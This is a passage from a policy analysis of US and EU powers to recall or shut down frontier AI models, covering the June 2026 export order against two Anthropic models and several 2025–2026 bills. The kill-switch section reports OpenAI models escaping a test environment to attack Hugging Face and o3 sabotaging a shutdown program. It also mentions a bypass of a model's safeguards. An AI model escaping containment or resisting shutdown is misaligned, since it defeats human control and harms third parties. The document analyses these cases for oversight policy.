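Product liability lets injured people sue a maker for damages. Russell wanted it to apply to anyone who publishes a dangerous model. At the hearing he imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, with a label advising customers not to keep too much in one place, and said nobody would accept the label as a defence. Lawsuits can also lead a company to change its product. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, while several families were suing it over harm to their children.

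But a lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt, takes years and ends in a payment. American courts rarely hold a company liable just for failing to recall a product. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, a company is liable for that failure only if the government ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or if the company started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. Without a recall law for AI, product liability puts little pressure on a company to recall a model.

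Emergency economic powers work faster, but Congress designed them for foreign threats. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on that act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from updating copies Americans already had. A similar order could stop a Chinese company from selling access to its model. The act gives a president little power over Alder, an American company with American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", which was one reason two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models.

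Finally, a court can order a company to stop a harmful practice. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models.

Private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits must have lost money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count resources it diverted to fight the practice it is challenging. The attorney general does not have to show any such loss. Whoever sues, a judge with no testing staff would have to decide how dangerous a model is by listening to rival experts, and then supervise any repairs. The nonprofits also want to stop companies from building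 future models. That is broader than a recall, which removes one faulty model until its maker fixes it.

### The European power

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a statute that covers recalling AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

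A developer that refuses the Commission's measures can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although the article's title refers only to a power to "request" them. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, more than twice the American maximum for a carmaker. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and, if the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, make that promise legally binding, unlike a similar promise made at the White House.

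The Commission can act where this is "necessary and appropriate", without the specific finding of probable death or injury that American device law requires. This broad standard helps it deal with dangers nobody predicted, but makes it harder for Alder to anticipate when the power will be used. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can move faster in an emergency.

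The power covers only the European market, so Alder could comply by blocking European users and still sell Heron in America. The act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have ordered any company to withdraw a model, so nobody knows how quickly it would act or whether a large American developer would obey.

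### The kill switch and models that nobody has released

Russell treated the kill switch and recall as separate duties. In his written testimony he called the kill switch a "termination obligation", an idea he took from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit. The obligation would require the provider to have a "demonstrably effective" way to stop a system, its copies, and any active programs the system had created.

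California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill did not become law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. The bill excluded copies outside the developer's control because developers of open models could not have shut them down, but those copies are also the hardest to stop. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A recall raises the same concern about customers who depend on the model.

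Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require a shutdown mechanism.

Recall could not have dealt with a case that arose in July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The agent was running on a combination of OpenAI models, one of which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said it had been measuring its models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompts them to attempt complex attacks. The models had broken out of the test environment and attacked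 Hugging Face.

A recall would not have helped in this case because the models had not yet been released. Requiring a test before release would not have helped either, because the harm happened during such a test. Russell's kill switch fits the case better, since breaking into other computers was one of the two triggers he named at the hearing. But OpenAI's staff had prompted the models to hack, and an alarm triggered by any hacking would go off in every test of this kind. The alarm would have to detect contact with machines outside the test, and someone would have to be ready to respond.

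The model also must not be able to reach the switch. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of tasks and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program anyway. The group contrived the situation, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is a good reason not to rely on a program that the model can edit. Cutting the network connection or the power from outside is cruder but safer. A developer should practise doing it, because an untested switch would hardly be "demonstrably effective", in Russell's phrase.

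OpenAI promised stronger protections around its future training and evaluations, but no US law required it to have a shutdown switch. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when they malfunction or escape human control. A House bill introduced on 23 July would close that gap.

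## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

The federal government has forced a released frontier model off the market once, in June 2026. It had no recall law to use, so the Commerce Department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals.

### Four days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The company considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people.

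Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites other sources who said the government had described the release as the first test of the voluntary order Trump signed on 2 June.

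On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today, citing Politico.

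The two sides describe Friday differently. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Amodei did argue that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat, which officials who were already alarmed may have taken as a refusal.

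The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. So a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people in under five hours, much faster than a car recall.

### How a limit on foreigners became a full withdrawal

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, but he did not tell it to withdraw anything.

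In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a company that shares controlled technology with an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle is treated as exporting it to India.

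That meant Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, which show roughly where a user is but not the user's nationality. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so it turned both models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that shutting them out could remove some of the people needed to repair the fault.

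Anthropic therefore withdrew the models completely in part because, in June 2026, it could not check its users' nationality. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told businesses to evaluate whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. A developer with such controls could obey an identical order and keep selling to Americans, including American criminals, whereas a recall would end sales to everyone.

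### Whether export law covers access to a model

The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice in which its Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it needs a licence from now on, without publishing a rule or allowing a period for comment. The bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities Lutnick cited:

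- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

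The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export, since the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. The bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

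Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also draws on how the rules treat ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. That exclusion applies even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work. Commerce's best argument is probably that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. But if the chance of laborious copying doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's replies one.

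Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled. This theory seems more promising, but it would justify only a limit on such answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them.

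The order's worldwide scope is its weakest part. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework plausible on its face, though he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

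No court settled the dispute over the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

### The way back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Lutnick could choose who used it, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

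On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. As reported, these conditions contain no deadline and nothing measurable. In its own post, which is more specific, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

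Anthropic also repaired the fault. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reported that this blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99 per cent of cases. That falls well short of Russell's condition for a product's return. If the classifier stopped exactly 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability

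1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Anthropic responds that whatever gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need. Since the repair, the classifier has also blocked more harmless programming requests from ordinary customers.

### Customers and allies

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch to another model or wait. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, which reduced the disruption. Legion had been adding Fable 5 to software that drafts and manages legal cases. Nolan reports that in Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model.

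Computer security workers complained the loudest. More than 80 executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They had a reasonable case, because the same skills help people repair software and attack it, and the order took the models from approved defenders too. It is unclear how much damage this did, because the public accounts describe lost access and trust but include little about attacks the models would have prevented.

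Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order removed it within days. Britain got no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute had examined both models before their release, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

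Competitors saw an opportunity, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. If foreign customers move to models from less careful developers, or to open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, the order may have made the next emergency harder to deal with.

### The episode measured against a recall

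The table compares the June order with the parts of a recall.

| Part | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models | No published threshold |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, which the National Security Agency reportedly reviewed | Lutnick gave no details in the letter |
| Notice | 90 minutes by telephone, by Anthropic's account, then an order with immediate effect | Tolerable in a real emergency |
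| Hearing | Calls before the order and meetings after it | No formal hearing or deadline for a decision |
| Scope | Two models and all foreign persons; in practice, every user | Far wider than the reported fault |
| Remedy | A new classifier and general promises | Dealt with the fault, but no published test for return |
| Appeal | A customer sued, then dropped the case | Untested |

The evidence matters most, but outsiders can see little of it. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Both points favour Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report.

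Officials may have known more. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, the shutdown is hard to justify, but the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

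On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

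Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. But Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision.

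### A necessary step or an arbitrary one

The case for the government is that a way round a model's safeguards can spread within hours, and a company with a new product to sell is a poor judge of how serious the problem is. The warning came from a firm that stood to gain financially if Fable 5 succeeded. By their account, officials tried persuasion first and issued the order as a last resort. Under device law, too, the order comes before the hearing. The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had made a fix.

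The case against the order starts with its target, Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An official told Axios that those models fell below the level Mythos had reached, but there was no published threshold, so nobody could check whether that was the reason.

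Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. The company was losing sales and preparing to list its shares, so it had financial reasons to object. But Amodei had already argued for a power to block releases, with protection against political favouritism, in an essay published days before the letter arrived.

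The evidence doesn't establish why the officials acted. If they believed the warning, the first few hours are fairly easy to defend. The following 18 days are much harder to defend, because Lutnick had time to publish a reason and a condition for the models' return, and published neither while they were offline. A narrower order might also have worked. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, and officials could have asked for all security questions to be sent there while everyone else kept working. They might have objected that they no longer trusted Anthropic's software to recognise a security question.

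The order also did not give officials a power they could use on every dangerous model. Its legal basis requires a threat from abroad, so it would be poorly suited to a chatbot that encouraged American teenagers to harm themselves. The export rules also exempt software that its maker has already published widely, so they probably don't cover most open-weight models. The order worked partly because Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A company that went to court immediately might have won.

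The order works well enough as a threat, though, without a court's approval. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of approved partners. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress saw a danger in this, because developers may become less open with the government about their models, and the voluntary tests depend on that openness.

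## Writing the powers into statute: the bills of 2025 and 2026

The June order rested on export law because Congress had never passed a law about dangerous models. From September 2025 on, some members wrote bills, drafts and outlines that would have made parts of the 2023 request binding, but none had become law as of early December 2026.

### Eight proposals compared

In the table, blocking means preventing a model's release, and withdrawal means removing a model that people already use. "Open" marks a point that the sponsors have not settled or that public accounts leave unclear.

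| Proposal | Models covered | Tests and audits | Can officials block a release? | Can they withdraw a released model? | Appeal | Largest penalty | Overrides state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal), September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests; no compulsory audit | Only if the developer refuses to take part | No | None named | At least $1 million a day | No |
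| Great American AI Act draft (Obernolte, Trahan), June 2026 | Large developers' frontier models | Licensed outside auditors, twice a year | Open | Open | Open | $1 million a day | Yes, for three years |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner), July 2026 | Models with dangerous abilities | National Security Agency gets the model 21 days before release | Apparently not; fines for withholding access | Open | Open | At least $100,000 a day | Open |
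| Kill-switch bill (Lieu, Moran), July 2026 | A federal agency decides | Open | Perhaps, by emergency order | Yes, in an emergency | Open | $20 million a day | Open |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan), July 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Yearly outside audit; continuing checks on the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | A hearing, then federal courts in Washington | $10 million per violation per day | Yes; a later version does not |
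| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Frontier models | Government and outside experts | Yes, until an audit confirms compliance | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer), November 2026 | Frontier models | Government testers inside companies | Yes | Apparently, in an emergency | Open | Civil penalties, amount open | No |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff), December 2026 | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Yes, until officials approve it | Open | Open | Open | No |

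### Holding a model back before release

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for licences, introduced a narrower bill on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require anyone who builds a model using more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model, and publishing the weights would count as deploying it.

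But the bill has no pass mark and doesn't require officials to finish their tests before release. If Alder gave the department everything it asked for, Alder could start selling Heron the next day, and even a terrible test result would not stop the sales.

The senators seem to have intended this, since the programme's stated purpose is to give Congress data. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also draw up options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence. Gathering evidence first is sensible, but Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone could refuse a release.

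The bill also relies on a fixed compute threshold, which would miss distilled models. The Energy Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, avoided this problem in a July 2026 bill that defines a frontier model by what it can do (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The bill covers any model, or system combining several models, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. That would include a distilled Heron, and probably the combination of OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July. As with any definition based on capability, a developer would have to test its model to know whether the law applies.

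Warner's bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The agency could study a model before its release but apparently could not block it. A later bill would have set up an AI Safety Board and allowed 45 days of access.

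In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST write enforceable standards for frontier AI. Under her framework, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards. Writing enforceable standards would be a big change for NIST. But the framework is a set of principles with no legislative text. A committee aide told reporters that penalties would have to be negotiated later, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

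Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, went further with the MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December. It would create a licensing system in which officials must approve an advanced model before its release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Of these proposals, it comes closest to what Bengio and Russell wanted in 2023.

The draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators working inside AI companies would test each model before anyone used it, even the company's own staff. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require set levels of human oversight. Together these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, which none of the three witnesses had requested.

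Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, the Secretary could halt Heron without any published standard for judging it. That is better than no emergency power, but it would only partly solve the problem of June 2026.

### Withdrawing a model that people already use

The power to block a model's release does not help when a fault appears three weeks afterwards. Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026, days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, addressed such faults more directly than the Senate bills did.

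The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the act, notes that its sponsors took seven weeks to turn a draft into a bill, which is fast for Congress. Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

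The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is the same as in California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

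The Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault. It would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. One emergency could therefore keep Heron off the market for 135 days without a renewal.

Alder could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to prove the case for the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington and, if it lost, to the appeals court there. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

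Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June contained no such details or conditions. The FRONTIER Act would have required him to supply both, and Anthropic would have argued its case at a hearing instead of by telephone. It might still have lost. Anthropic argued that other models could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, but in the House text, the bill's exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", which rules out a rival's chatbot.

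The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That is meant to prevent another improvised order, but it might not have prevented the one in June, because Lutnick cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary could do the same.

This power is weaker than the recall Russell had in mind, which required the developer to prove that its model was fit to return. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary bears the burden of proof, and the order lapses unless renewed. The power also excludes smaller harms. For example, a chatbot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time, would probably never reach 50 victims in a single incident.

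The bill's definition of a frontier model, like California's, also does not account for distillation, so an order against Heron might leave a cheap distilled version with the same fault on sale. The Commerce official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation, but the bill gives the official no power to lower it.

The other bill, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep a kill switch for their most powerful models. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Roll Call reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

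Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Moran stressed that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control it. Under their bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. An agency can update a definition faster than Congress can, but CISA is a politically awkward choice. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to the agency had already helped hold up the long-term renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats.

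The size of the fine matters because a company can decide that disobeying is cheaper. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day. A $20 million fine would be nearly three quarters of a day's revenue, while a $1 million fine would be less than 4 per cent. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million fine applies to each violation, so its fines could be the largest of all if a company committed several. The Act would also make deliberate violations crimes.

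Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account, says the draft would let officials block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A company spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that Anthropic had advocated since June.

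Critics thought the draft was too protective of companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The June order had shown that officials could stop a model with a vague statute and a threatening letter, even though no statute specifically gave them that power. A narrow law could take that option away, which is a loss only to the extent that one trusts the officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a narrow law because it was the target of that letter.

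### Who would do the checking

The sponsors also disagree about whether the government should examine models itself. The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, and Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. The Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on private "independent verification organizations". Cantwell would use both. An aide to her committee suggested that national security experts should test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

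The FRONTIER Act has the most developed system of private checks, and it places more duties on larger developers. A developer counts as large if over three years it takes in more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. This definition mostly closes the gap that California's revenue threshold leaves for well-funded start-ups. A laboratory that sold nothing would still be exempt from the audits, but it could be subject to an emergency order.

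A developer must also retain a licensed verifier once it reaches $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The verifier can examine the developer's unredacted records at any time, and judges whether the developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. The June draft, the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), contained the same test.

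That is a lot to ask of a private firm. A verifier assessing Heron would have to weigh the benefits to millions of customers against a small chance of a pandemic, and nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, which is another reason for officials to set the acceptable level of risk and leave the verifier to check whether it is met.

The bill handles the verifier's incentives better. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business. But developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers, which the experiment in Gujarat suggests is a mistake. Applicants for a licence would also have to show independence from the AI industry, and it is unclear whether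 METR, which has disclosed social ties to the companies, would qualify.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

For about three weeks in September 2026, the Senate seemed close to a bill of its own. Three senators ran the talks. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, largely controlled which bills reached the floor. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was the senior Democrat involved. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session to amend and vote on AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

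On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. About a day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, though the talks remained the most likely route to a law that year.

The senators published no text, but two Senate aides and others described the terms to Reuters. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the Reuters account. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also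 override state AI laws.

A duty of care is more flexible than a list of tests. It would not specify which experiments Alder had to run on Heron, but a court could hold Alder responsible for skipping an obvious precaution. But courts usually decide what counts as reasonable care after somebody has been hurt. The power to block was supposed to apply earlier, though apparently only to releases, and nothing reported about the talks suggests that the senators discussed a recall.

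The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz said he wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call. The choice matters because an official who wants to block Heron needs evidence that will hold up in court. The government depends on private firms' findings if only they have examined Heron, but using government testers gives a president who controls them a lot of influence over which models they find dangerous.

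Other senators and outside groups pressed for something stronger. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. A week later Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

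By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated that any vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. The same day, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House.

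Warner then asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that Warner would keep trying. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

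Warner's bill could still pass later despite the objection. Unanimous consent would have been a strange way to create a major new power over an industry, but with the talks stalled and an election five weeks away, it was the only quick way to pass the bill.

### Why nothing passed

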